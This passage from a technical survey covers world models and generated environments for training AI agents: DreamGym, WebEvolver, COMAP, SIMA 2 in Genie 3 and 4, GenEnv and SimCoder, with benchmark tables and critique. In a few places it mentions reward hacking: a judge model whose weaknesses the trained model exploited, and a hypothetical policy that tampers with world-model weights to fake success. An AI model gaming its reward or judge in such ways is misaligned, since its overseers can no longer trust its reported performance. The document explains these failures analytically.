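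### Practising without the website

Letting agents practice on real websites is slow and risky, and many sites can't be reset between attempts. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, in which agents practice with a language model, called an experience model, instead of the real sites.

The experience model generates a clean list of what is on a page rather than the page's code, so it has less to predict. Before each prediction, it reasons in writing about what the action would do. Its input includes the task, the history and a few similar past transitions retrieved from a replay buffer. Chen and colleagues trained the model on recorded real trajectories, along with another language model's explanations of why each action had led to the next state.

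The buffer starts with real data and grows as the agent practises, so the experience model can draw on examples that resemble the agent's latest behaviour. However, the experience model generates these new entries. If it generates a red kettle that doesn't exist in the real environment, the buffer can supply that kettle as an example for later predictions. Unlike a return to the real environment, the buffer can't reveal that a prediction was wrong.

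DreamGym also generates new tasks. It starts from tasks on which the agent's attempts had mixed results, as measured by the variance of their rewards:

V = (1/n) Σ_i (r_i − r̄)²

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and r̄ is the average over n attempts. V is 0.25, its highest possible value, if four of eight attempts succeed, and zero if all succeed or all fail. GenEnv, another system with a learned task generator, is also designed to generate tasks of intermediate difficulty.

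The table gives success rates in percent for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, tested in the original environments. WebArena-Lite is a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 35.1 | 68.0 | 5.5 |
| GRPO in the original environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
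| GRPO in DreamGym, then in the original | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The zero excludes the real data used to train the experience model. All of these gains come from training, because the agent doesn't use the experience model afterward.

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice six times in each environment, using three agents and two learning algorithms. In ALFWorld, practice in DreamGym alone did worse than real practice every time, by 2 to 9 percentage points. In WebShop, it did better twice and worse four times. In WebArena-Lite, it always did better, but the success rate never exceeded 14.5%. WebArena-Lite has only 165 tasks, so the table's difference between 6.1% and 9.1% is five tasks. The result in the last row is more impressive, because a short period of real practice after DreamGym beat 80,000 real steps on all three benchmarks. This suggests that imagined practice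 is most useful as preparation.

Without the replay buffer, success fell from 63.9% to 59.2% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% in WebArena-Lite. The drop shows that looking up past examples helps, but it doesn't show that continuing to add imagined ones does. Leaving out the written reasoning or the new tasks lowered success further.

### Retraining both models on the agent's trajectories

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrains the world model on real data that the agent collects. The researchers began with Llama-3.3-70B as a web agent and had it attempt 1,516 tasks on live websites. The same language model judged which attempts had succeeded, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent on those. They also fine-tuned a second copy of Llama on the trajectories to predict the next page from the current page and the action. They then repeated the procedure with the improved agent.

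After two rounds, the agent and the world model generated imagined trajectories of up to seven steps for tasks that the agent had failed on the real sites. The agent had no successes to imitate on these tasks. The researchers added the trajectories that the judge accepted to the final agent's training data.

The table shows results for this training and for look-ahead separately. With look-ahead, the agent proposes up to three actions, the world model simulates one or two steps after each, and GPT-4o picks the most promising action. The figures are success rates in percent on two benchmarks that use live websites.

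| Agent | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no fine-tuning | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| One round of real successes | 38.7 | 15.1 |
| Three rounds of real successes | 38.7 | 17.0 |
| WebEvolver | 42.5 | 22.6 |
| WebEvolver, one-step look-ahead | 46.2 | 28.3 |
| WebEvolver, two-step look-ahead | 51.4 | 24.5 |

On WebVoyager, imitating real successes added 5.7 percentage points in the first round and then stopped helping. The imagined trajectories added another 3.8 points, and two-step look-ahead added 8.9. With 473 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 3.8 points could partly be luck. Mind2Web-Live has only 53 tasks, so each task changes the success rate by almost 2 points.

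GPT-4o, which wasn't involved in the agent's training, took part in the look-ahead and also judged whether the agent had succeeded in the final test. Some of the larger gain of 8.9 points may therefore come from choosing actions that GPT-4o rates highly. That can't explain the whole gain, because the same agent reached only 44.6% with WebDreamer, in which GPT-4o both predicted and scored the outcomes.

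The second round made the world model much better at predicting the next page. GPT-4o, again the judge, scored its predictions 51 out of 100 after the first round and 73 after the second. But the score fell to 52 for the second page of a rollout and 45 for the third, and the training trajectories ran for up to seven steps. Fang and colleagues argue that false pages do little harm in training because the agent only has to learn which actions to take, and that they may even add useful variety. That is plausible for an invented headline, since the agent can still learn how to open an article, but an invented button is more harmful because it teaches the agent an action that won't work.

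*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu et al., 2026) says that a system co-evolves only if at least two of its parts adapt and keep reshaping each other's development. Exchanging information is not enough. WebEvolver only partly meets this standard. The agent's trajectories were used to update the world model twice, but the world model contributed to the agent's training only once, at the end, and the final agent collected no new data for the world model.

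### A world model that advises on every step

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains both the agent and the world model throughout three rounds. The agent drafts an action, and the world model predicts what would happen next. The agent then keeps or replaces the draft and carries out its choice in the real environment. The result becomes training data for the world model, while the agent learns when and how to revise its drafts.

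The agent uses the world model here for advice and not as a practice environment, since it takes every training action in the actual environment. To protect the agent from bad advice early in training, the method replaces predictions that seem unreliable with the actual next state. At test time the actual next state isn't available in advance, so the agent has to rely on the prediction.

The table shows the average success rate (%) over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench for agents built on two sizes of Qwen3. Imagine-then-Plan, the strongest baseline, also looks ahead but keeps its world model fixed.

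| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 42.4 | 55.2 |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 51.5 | 69.5 |
| COMAP | 60.2 | 72.1 |

The larger agent's average across six scores rose only 2.6 points over the baseline. The smaller agent's rose 8.6 points, but over 40% of that gain came from ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar settings. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 48.5% to 70.7%.

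These scores combine the effects of training and look-ahead, because the agent also uses its world model during the test. When Liu and colleagues left out the predicted next state, success in ALFWorld fell by 9.8% for the smaller agent and 24.1% for the larger one. Look-ahead therefore appears to account for much of the result.

One experiment tested whether the world model needs to keep learning by freezing it after its initial training. The score counted only predictions of facts that an action changes, so copying the rest of the scene didn't raise it. Freezing lowered this score by 26.9% for the smaller model and 29.1% for the larger. This is good evidence that the world model needs data from the changing agent to stay accurate. The experiment measured only predictions, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent would fail with a frozen world model.

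Fresh data also improved predictions more than COMAP's self-distillation did. For Qwen3-8B, the average prediction score was 57.3 after fine-tuning on a fixed dataset and 84.0 after training on the agent's own transitions. Self-distillation raised it to 90.3. In self-distillation, a slowly updated copy of the world model receives the actual next state and assigns a probability to each word the world model could have generated. The world model learns to match those probabilities in addition to the recorded text.

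Even this world model would be poorly suited to practice over many steps. In ScienceWorld, the smaller version's score fell from 86 when predicting one step ahead to 32 when predicting ten. The agent's success rate fell from 52% to 25% when it planned ten steps ahead, so COMAP looks only one step ahead.

### Why exact wording is a poor target

Fine-tuning normally trains a language model to reproduce the recorded observation word for word. Suppose the record reads "On the table you see a mug and a tomato." The sentence "You see a tomato and a mug on the table" is just as useful to an agent, but the usual loss counts many of its words as errors. If the model's output instead places the mug on the shelf, the most important fact is wrong even though nearly every word matches the record.

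*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) replaces this target with a reward for getting the meaning right. The language model reasons about an action and then predicts the next state ŝ. A separate embedding model E turns the prediction and the actual next state s into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The reward is

r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

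where τ sets how close the two have to be. GRPO then makes the predictions that earn a reward more likely. All the data come from the model's own attempts in the real environment, with no demonstrations and no information about which attempts succeeded.

The same language model makes the predictions and later acts as the agent, so there is no separate world model to practise in. The purpose is to teach the language model how the environment works before it learns to complete tasks. The table shows success rates in percent on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

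| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting exact wording | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Predicting meaning | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Exact wording, then task success | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Meaning, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict meaning more than doubled the agent's success rate in ALFWorld, while learning to predict exact wording left it almost unable to act. The exact-wording version also had no reasoning step, so the choice of what to predict may not explain the whole difference. A control that rewarded only the correct output format reached 15.1%, so practice with the format explains little of the gain.

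Asking a language model to judge the predictions worked worse than comparing embeddings. When a judge gave graded scores, success in ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, and the judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses. The researchers also had to remove most of the easy examples from the training data. Otherwise, invalid actions, which made up 43% of the untrained agent's actions in ALFWorld, dominated the training and the model collapsed.

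Similarity of meaning can still miss a detail on which everything depends. "Red: in stock" and "Red: out of stock" may have similar embeddings, but they call for different actions. *Beyond State Consistency* therefore trains the world model on whether its prediction would support the action actually taken. A fixed agent π gives the recorded next action a probability after the real state and another after the predicted state, and the reward is

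−|log π(a | ŝ) − log π(a | s)|

The reward is highest when the two probabilities are equal. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that using this reward made whole rollouts considerably more consistent without lowering exact-match accuracy on single steps. But the reward depends on the fixed agent, and another agent may respond to details that the first ignores.

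### Co-evolution beyond web agents

Distribution shift affects text world models too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls the result hallucination drift and identifies it as a problem in every way of using these models for practice. One remedy is to keep the facts in a database that the agent's actions read and change. The database would list the kettle's available colours, so a "Red" button could appear only if there was a red kettle. But somebody has to build the database, and an open-ended website is hard to represent in one.

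Updating the world model along with the agent could limit drift without such a database. The survey, from June 2026, describes two systems that do this, WebEvolver and DynaWeb. DynaWeb updates both within the same reinforcement-learning process, mixing imagined rollouts with a small share of real expert trajectories. Both systems are for web agents, and the survey finds that evidence for co-evolution in other settings is rare. COMAP is a partial exception. It updates both the agent and the world model on household, science and tool-use tasks, but its agent never practises in imagined rollouts.

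## Generated worlds as training grounds for new agents

Researchers can check a world model of WebShop against WebShop itself, for example by looking up whether the shop sells a red kettle. The simulated Doom and the robot's simulated kitchen also have originals. Other world models generate environments that never existed, such as a candy store made from one sentence of text. There is no correct next frame to compare with the model's prediction of the candy store. Its value as a training ground depends on whether an agent that practises there gets better at tasks elsewhere.

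Generated worlds are attractive for training agents because they offer variety. An agent that trains in a single kitchen can succeed by memorising where the shelf is. If the kitchen changes with every attempt, the agent has to look for the shelf.

Technically, the step from one environment to many is small. A world model of a single game predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and actions. A model that can produce many worlds gets one more input, a description c:

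p(o_{t+1} | o_{≤t}, a_{≤t}, c)

Here o is the frames, a is the actions, and c is a text or starting image that determines which world to generate. The same network must predict what happens when someone walks forward in a candy store, a forest or a city street, including ones that nobody has filmed.

### POET, PAIRED and the search for every environment

Researchers generated environments for their agents before neural networks could draw them. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), Wang, Lehman and colleagues trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that an algorithm kept changing. POET keeps a set of pairs, each made up of a course and the policy learning to cross it. Periodically, it copies a course and changes a few parameters, such as gap width or stump height. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing policies. It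 also tests policies on each other's courses and replaces a course's current policy if another does better.

These transfers were important. On flat ground, one walker had learned to shuffle along almost on its knees. A copy on a course with stumps learned to stand up to get over them, and when POET moved that copy back to the flat course, it beat the original. Walkers trained from the start on some of the hardest courses never learned to cross them, but POET's walkers did.

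POET needs somebody to decide which scores count as trivial and hopeless. PAIRED, from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trains a network to design the environments instead. If this designer earned a reward whenever the agent failed, it would soon learn to wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewards the designer for the difference between their returns U in the environment θ:

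Regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

The antagonist is also trained to increase this difference, while the protagonist is trained to reduce it. In a maze where the goal is walled off, both agents score 0, so the designer gets no reward. It also gets none for an empty room that both cross easily. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point and the antagonist gets there 80% of the time and the protagonist 30%, the regret is 0.5. Such a maze is clearly solvable, but the protagonist hasn't mastered it.

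Regret compares an agent's performance with that of the best possible policy, which PAIRED approximates with the antagonist. If neither agent can solve a difficult maze yet, PAIRED gives that maze the same score as an impossible one.

Both systems search a narrow space. POET's courses all come from the same handful of numbers, so it could never produce a course with a door. Jeff Clune, one of POET's authors, proposed something far broader in *AI-GAs* (2019). An AI-generating algorithm would learn its own network architectures and learning rules and generate its own training environments, so people would no longer design each part by hand. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), Clune suggested that the environments could come from a "Darwin-complete" search space, one that includes every type of environment. A neural network that produces the next state of any world, given an action, could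 provide such a space.

A universal world model would be able to generate every useful environment but also a vast number of useless ones, so it would still need something like POET's filter or PAIRED's regret to choose what an agent should practise next.

### Gemini as teacher and judge

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known attempt at such a generator. The company's *Generating unlimited diverse training environments for future general agents* (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turns a single image into a 3D world that a person or an agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 2's worlds lasted at most 20 seconds and didn't respond in real time, according to Jackson's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* (2025). Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It starts from a text prompt and runs at 24 frames a second, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report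 in *Genie 3* that its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes.

Genie 3 generates the consequences of an agent's actions without being given the agent's goal. This is an advantage, because a model given the goal might be biased toward showing the agent reaching it. But without the goal, Genie 3 also supplies no reward, so an agent trained in its worlds needs tasks and scores from another source.

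The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind used Gemini for this. Their agent, SIMA 2, is itself a small Gemini model that receives the screen image and an instruction and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing commercial games, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Without this training, the same small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

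After this, SIMA 2 can go on learning without human demonstrations. The full procedure has four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the environment and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it went about it directly, without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
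4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts.

The researchers reworded the rubric until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. They can also give the results to the task setter, which then concentrates on SIMA 2's weakest skills.

The researchers first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in SIMA 2's training data. At first the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, and by the end it did so on all of them. Its average score also passed that of people with several hours' experience of the game. The researchers then added the task setter and let the agent practise more widely. To test the result, they gave the agent step-by-step instructions by hand, and within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. This last test is the most convincing because it doesn't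 depend on Gemini's scores, since the game's own code determines whether the shelter gets built.

### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

The researchers then used the same procedure in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, training the agent in urban worlds and testing it in natural ones. Most tasks involved navigation. In one training task, the agent had to find a lollipop in a candy store, and in one test task it had to walk to a red mushroom. The SIMA Team don't specify whether Gemini or people wrote these tasks.

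SIMA 2 could already find its way around some photorealistic worlds, although it had never trained in one. After practising in urban worlds, it scored higher on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural worlds, where it had not practised. The SIMA Team call this a first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

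The improvement on the natural worlds is good evidence that the agent didn't just memorise particular streets. But the scores come from the same kind of judge that supplied the training signal, so some of the gain could come from behaviour that Gemini rates highly but that doesn't improve navigation.

The test worlds also came from the same world model as the training worlds. If Genie 3 lets an agent slip through hedges in a city, it may do so in a forest too, and an agent that learned this in the city would score well in both. The split between urban and natural worlds tests whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar scenery, but not whether it relies on errors that all of Genie's worlds share. Finding that out would require testing the agent outside Genie after its practice there, for example in ASKA or on a physical robot, and the researchers report no such test. They also don't compare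 the practice in Genie with an equal amount of extra practice in ordinary games, so they haven't measured the benefit of generated worlds over hand-written ones.

In the SIMA Team's procedure, the scored attempts train only SIMA 2, and Genie 3 stays unchanged. The team mention a virtuous cycle between better world models and better agents, but their experiment covers only training the agent. SIMA 2 went through the third step of the four-step loop in a world model trained on other data.

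Training Genie on SIMA 2's experience would not be straightforward either. Video of an attempt in Genie shows only what Genie generated, so Genie would learn to repeat its own output, including its mistakes. The two could train each other only if SIMA 2 used its new skills in another environment, such as a game, and Genie trained on recordings of what happened there.

### What Genie 4 adds

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* describes it as the company's most realistic and interactive world model so far. People can change a world while they are in it by typing what should happen, such as a change in the weather or a new character arriving. The model generates sound along with the images, and its characters can hold conversations, so an agent's environment can include simulated people. Gemini Omni, another Google model, helps keep the scenes close to real-world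 appearance and behaviour, and other Gemini models help keep them coherent.

For training agents, the most useful addition may be the ability to change the world by typing while the agent is acting in it. A researcher could wait until the agent has nearly reached the mushroom and then type that fog comes down. In a hand-written game, someone would have to program the fog beforehand.

Google DeepMind lists many limitations of the model. Objects and details can change or drift, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or when somebody moves around the scene. The model has trouble with interactions among several independent characters. It can't reproduce real places exactly, and text in its worlds is often illegible unless the prompt contains it.

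Genie 4's physics is better than Genie 3's but still imperfect. Google DeepMind says the model handles collisions and aerodynamics accurately, according to The Indian Express. Google opened Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported at the time that complex physical interactions and long-term consistency were still open research problems, and that camera movements lag behind the controls.

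Reports differ on how long a generated world lasts. Google DeepMind's page describes a few minutes of continuous interaction, while The Indian Express reports that a world stays consistent for two minutes. Mynavi News, citing the official model page, reports that continuous use is currently about one minute, and that the older Genie 3 can now run for up to three. Any of these durations would let an agent practise walking to a mushroom, but would be too short for the hour of gathering and building that SIMA 2 managed in ASKA.

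Nobody has yet shown that training in Genie 4 improves an agent. Google DeepMind lists generated worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application, and reports no training results. It shows two ways of connecting Gemini to Genie 4. In one, which Mynavi News describes, Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the generated scene, splits a goal into steps, checks the images to see whether each step has succeeded, and changes the plan if it hasn't. In the other, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the video. The demonstration shows Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo, playing checkers.

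A robot policy can't learn how to grip from this demonstration, because Genie 4 received captions rather than the robot's poses. A caption such as "the robot moves the piece forward" already contains the outcome, and a video that matches it doesn't show which joint movements would produce that outcome, or whether the fingers would have dropped the piece. In the Veo test of Gemini robot policies, the video model received the robot's poses and had to generate what followed from them. The Genie 4 demonstration may still be useful for visualising a plan.

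### What critics say about ground truth

The usual complaint about training in generated worlds is that they contain no ground truth. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that a model can produce a convincing ball rolling down a hill without any grasp of physics, and that plausibility is easiest to fake until somebody does something unexpected. An agent that learns from inaccurate physics could become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. A year earlier, TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) raised a more practical doubt about whether models this expensive would soon have valuable uses.

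The term "ground truth" covers two separate worries here. One is that a generated world may not behave like the real one. TechRadar's example illustrates this worry, which applies to some extent to every simulator, including hand-written ones.

The other worry is that a neural world keeps no record of what has happened in it. In the SIMA Team's research environments, a program can look up a cube's position to determine whether the agent has lifted it. Commercial games rarely give access to such data, so for those the team used software to read on-screen messages, such as a notice that the player has collected wood. Genie 3 provides neither object positions nor such messages. It produces only a sequence of images, which a person or another model has to judge. If the lollipop turns into a candy cane while the agent is facing the other way, there is no record of what it should have been.

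### A generator that aims for a 50% success rate

A system has to choose which tasks to generate, however it represents its worlds. In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a language model to choose tasks for agents that work with text and software tools. They call this model an environment simulator, but it generates tasks (Ĝ in Yang's notation) and doesn't predict the consequences of actions (T̂). Each task comes with a way to check the answer, such as the correct call to a software tool.

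The generator produces n variations of a task, the agent attempts them, and k attempts succeed. With p̂ = k/n as the success rate, the generator's reward is

R_env = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

The target α is 0.5, and β controls how quickly the reward falls on either side. At β = 10, for example, the generator would receive a reward of 1 for a batch that the agent solves half the time, 0.20 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0.08 for one it never solves.

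The target of one half comes from a calculation about policy gradients. If an agent succeeds with probability p and the algorithm subtracts the expected reward, the average squared size of the gradient is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The agent therefore gets the strongest training signal from tasks it solves half the time. DreamGym's choice of tasks with mixed results follows the same logic.

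In every round, GRPO trains the agent on the new tasks, and the generator learns to imitate its own most highly rewarded tasks. The generator's update excludes batches with a success rate outside 0.4 to 0.6. This cutoff probably affects the generator's training more than the weighting formula does, because within that range, at β = 10, the formula would give the best batch only about 10% more influence than the worst.

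The paper also includes a theorem that the reward will rank task types correctly, given enough attempts. If the agent solves one type 50% of the time and another 80% of the time, the probability that the reward ranks the wrong one higher after n attempts at each type is at most 4e^(−0.02n). This limit falls below 5% at about 220 attempts per type. With eight attempts it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, though the actual error rate may be much lower.

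The table compares the trained agent with the untrained model it started from and with a much larger model. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | GenEnv, 7B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 14.2 | 54.5 | 65.3 |
| BFCL, calls to software tools | 7.0 | 41.8 | 5.5 |
| API-Bank, calls to software tools | 61.6 | 79.1 | 74.4 |
| Bamboogle, multi-step questions | 68.0 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
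| TravelPlanner | 14.3 | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 | 47.9 |

GenEnv's lead over the larger Llama model comes entirely from BFCL. On the other four benchmarks, Llama averages 58.5 and GenEnv 56.6. The ALFWorld figures also aren't comparable with DreamGym's, because the researchers split each household task into single steps and tested each step separately.

GenEnv also trained on an ordinary dataset, so its gain over the untrained model includes the effect of that data. A better test of the difficulty reward is to compare GenEnv with a version whose generator makes new tasks every round but never learns from the results. GenEnv did 12.3% better. It also scored 0.458 on validation, while an agent trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 0.438 with about 3.3 times as much synthetic data.

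During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 14% and then mostly stayed between 40% and 60%. The average response grew from 137 to 204 tokens (pieces of words), which the researchers take as a sign that the tasks were getting harder. Length is a rough measure of difficulty, since longer instructions can produce longer answers without requiring more skill.

An agent can also succeed half the time for reasons unrelated to its skill. If half of the generator's answers are wrong, a perfect agent will fail half the time, and the generator will earn its highest reward. The same happens when a task amounts to guessing a coin toss. PAIRED's regret avoids the coin-toss problem because the antagonist can't guess any better than the protagonist, so the difference between their average returns is zero. GenEnv checks that a tool call has the right format and runs, but a call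 can pass both checks and still be the wrong one.

GenEnv fits Zong and colleagues' definition of co-evolution because the agent and the generator keep adapting to each other. GenEnv adapts the choice of tasks, so errors in a world model's predictions would need a different correction.

### Worlds written in code

A generator can also write its worlds as code. In *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026), a language model called SimCoder builds 3D environments in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used game engine. Given a description or a picture of, say, a residential neighbourhood with a park, SimCoder writes and runs code that places buildings, trees and other ready-made objects in a scene.

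Whenever SimCoder adds or moves an object, a program calculates whether objects overlap, hang in the air or lie outside the scene. After each stage of construction, a vision-language model looks at screenshots from several angles and scores how well they match the request. In one example, SimCoder built a maze out of containers. The program found five collisions, and the vision-language model gave the maze 1 out of 5 because the containers blocked every path. SimCoder removed some of the containers, then saved the repair as a general procedure for later mazes.

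The system can also guarantee that a navigation task has a solution. The engine keeps a map of every surface an agent can walk on, and SimCoder uses it to pick a start and a goal with a walkable path between them. POET and PAIRED could only infer from their agents' performance that an environment was solvable. The agent succeeds when its recorded position is close enough to the goal, so no model has to judge success from a video.

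In tests on nine scenes, a coding model without special tools scored 0.16 out of 1 for overall quality. Tools for handling the engine raised this to 0.45, and the checks added another 0.10. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding model, scenes built from text alone scored 0.99 for avoiding collisions, though this fell to 0.86 when SimCoder also had to follow a reference image. The text-only scenes scored only 0.63 for matching the request, as judged by a vision-language model. The system can verify a scene's geometry far better than it can verify that the scene matches the request.

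Like GenEnv, the system adapts to the learner. After each round, SimCoder receives the agent's results in its prompt and makes the next environments harder where the agent has stopped improving and easier where it is stuck. SimCoder's weights don't change. In the experiment, the navigating agent also learned without changing its weights, by building up a list of written rules. Training in fixed environments raised the agent's success rate by about 22 percentage points, while training with both sides adapting raised it by 40, or 18 more.

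A world written in code has clear advantages when something needs to be checked. The engine stores the position of every object, so an object doesn't turn into something else when the agent looks away. Agents can exploit this kind of world too, as the hide-and-seek players did, but it is easier to repair than a learned one.

However, these checks only compare a world with its own rules. They can establish that the agent reached the goal in the simulation, which addresses the concern that nothing records what happened. Establishing that a real wet handle would slip as the simulated one does requires evidence from the physical world, for a game engine as much as for Genie.

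Neural worlds are far more varied than coded ones. Code can in principle describe anything a computer can simulate, so a programming language is as good a candidate for Clune's search space as a neural network. In practice, SimCoder arranges objects from a library, and its tested tasks all involve navigation. Google DeepMind's examples for Genie 4 include a satin ribbon winding through a meadow and a landscape with grass and a river made of stained glass. Genie 4 generates each of these from a prompt, whereas a programmer would have to build each as a separate project. However, nobody can look up the ribbon's position in the world Genie 4 generates.

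In the announcement that The Indian Express quotes, Google DeepMind describes hybrid world models as a promising path. These would combine the structured reasoning of code and language models with the detailed images of a model like Genie. The code could keep track of where the lollipop is while the neural network draws the store around it. The two parts would have to agree. If the network drew the lollipop on the wrong shelf, the agent would see it in one place but be rewarded according to its location in the code.

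## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Genie 4 can fill a generated world with characters that hold conversations, and GenEnv uses one language model to set tasks for another. In systems like these, it isn't obvious which parts are the agent and which are the environment.

Under the standard rule, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, whatever the agent can't change at will belongs to its environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. A robot's motors are part of its environment, because the policy can command a joint to turn but can't guarantee that it will. The reward is also outside the agent, because a robot that could set its own reward would have no reason to move the mug.

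In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out that reinforcement learning leaves the agent out of the probability model. In p(s′, r | s, a), the action a only selects which distribution applies and has no probability of its own.

### One world model on either side of the line

A training program usually operates an environment through two commands. "Reset" starts a new attempt and returns the first observation, and "step" takes an action and returns the next observation and the reward. When a world model carries out these commands, it is the agent's environment. The policy submits one action at a time and has to continue from the result.

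The same network is part of the agent when the agent uses it to plan, as WebDreamer does. Li and colleagues cover both uses in their survey of text world models. The network has the same weights and makes the same errors in both, so whether it counts as agent or environment is mostly a matter of description.

The boundary between agent and environment matters more when the agent gains a kind of control over the world model that it wouldn't have over a real environment, such as a kitchen. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller could read the world model's hidden state, which helped it find movements that put out fireballs. Letting policy training adjust the world model's weights would be worse. If the task were to put mugs on shelves, the easiest way to raise the imagined return might then be to make the model generate mugs already on shelves. Dreamer 4 avoids this by keeping its transformer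 fixed while the policy trains in the world model.

### When an action is evidence of what the driver saw

An agent's behavior can also affect what a world model learns from the log. Suppose the log contains 1,000 moments of driving. In 100 of them, there is a hazard ahead that the driver can see but the car's camera can't, such as a child about to run into the road. The driver brakes in 90 of the 100 hazardous moments and in 10 of the 900 safe ones. When there is a hazard, the chance of a crash is 10% if the driver brakes and 80% otherwise. Without a hazard, the car never crashes.

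On average, nine crashes follow the 100 moments of braking, and eight follow the 900 moments without it. A world model that receives only the camera image and the action will learn the rates in the middle column. The last column gives the rates for a driver who always brakes or never brakes, without looking for hazards.

| Action | Crash rate in the log | Crash rate if chosen regardless of hazards |
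|---|---|---|
| Brake | 9% | 1% |
| Don't brake | 0.9% | 8% |

A policy trained in this world model would learn not to brake. It would then crash about nine times as often as the model predicted.

The rates in the log are accurate, but they combine what braking does with what it reveals about the road. Let h stand for whether there is a hazard. The two columns are

P(crash | a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · P(crash | h, a)

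P(crash | do(a)) = Σ_h P(h) · P(crash | h, a)

where do(a) means that somebody sets the action without regard to h. In the log, a hazard is present 90% of the time when the driver brakes. But braking doesn't put children in the road, so the second formula uses the overall rate of 10%.

The log already contains plenty of examples of both actions, and more recordings of the same driver would only reinforce the error. A world model learns the true effects of actions only if its input includes whatever the actor based those actions on.

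*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent can mislead its own world model in this way. To save computation, some world models, including MuZero's, predict the result of a series of actions without generating the observations in between, but the policy that produced the log had those observations.

In their example, an agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives -0.5 and running away gives 0. An agent that decides in advance to hug will get 0.25 on average. But if the agent in the log mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, the world model will predict a reward close to 1 for entering the forest and hugging. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, it will choose the forest, where even the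 best policy gets only 0.5 on average.

Random actions would remove the bias, since they carry no information about the bear, but an agent acting at random may need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting states. Rezende and colleagues instead give the world model an extra variable z, taken from the policy's computation between its internal state and its action. The model learns how z varies and what follows from each combination of z and action, then averages over z. This requires the policy to give every action some probability at every value of z.

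The full loop offers a simpler remedy for the car. A policy that sees only the camera image can't brake in response to hidden hazards, so its log would show what braking does. Recordings of people are harder to correct, because people know things that no sensor has captured. The players whose recordings trained Dreamer 4 could remember where they had seen ore many minutes earlier, while the world model's memory is far shorter. In principle, the model could learn that digging tends to reveal ore, when the players were digging where they knew the ore was.

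### Sequence models that learn from their own choices

Some models predict actions and observations as a single sequence, much as a language model predicts words. Such a model can generate both the agent's actions and the environment's observations in a rollout, which creates a problem that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

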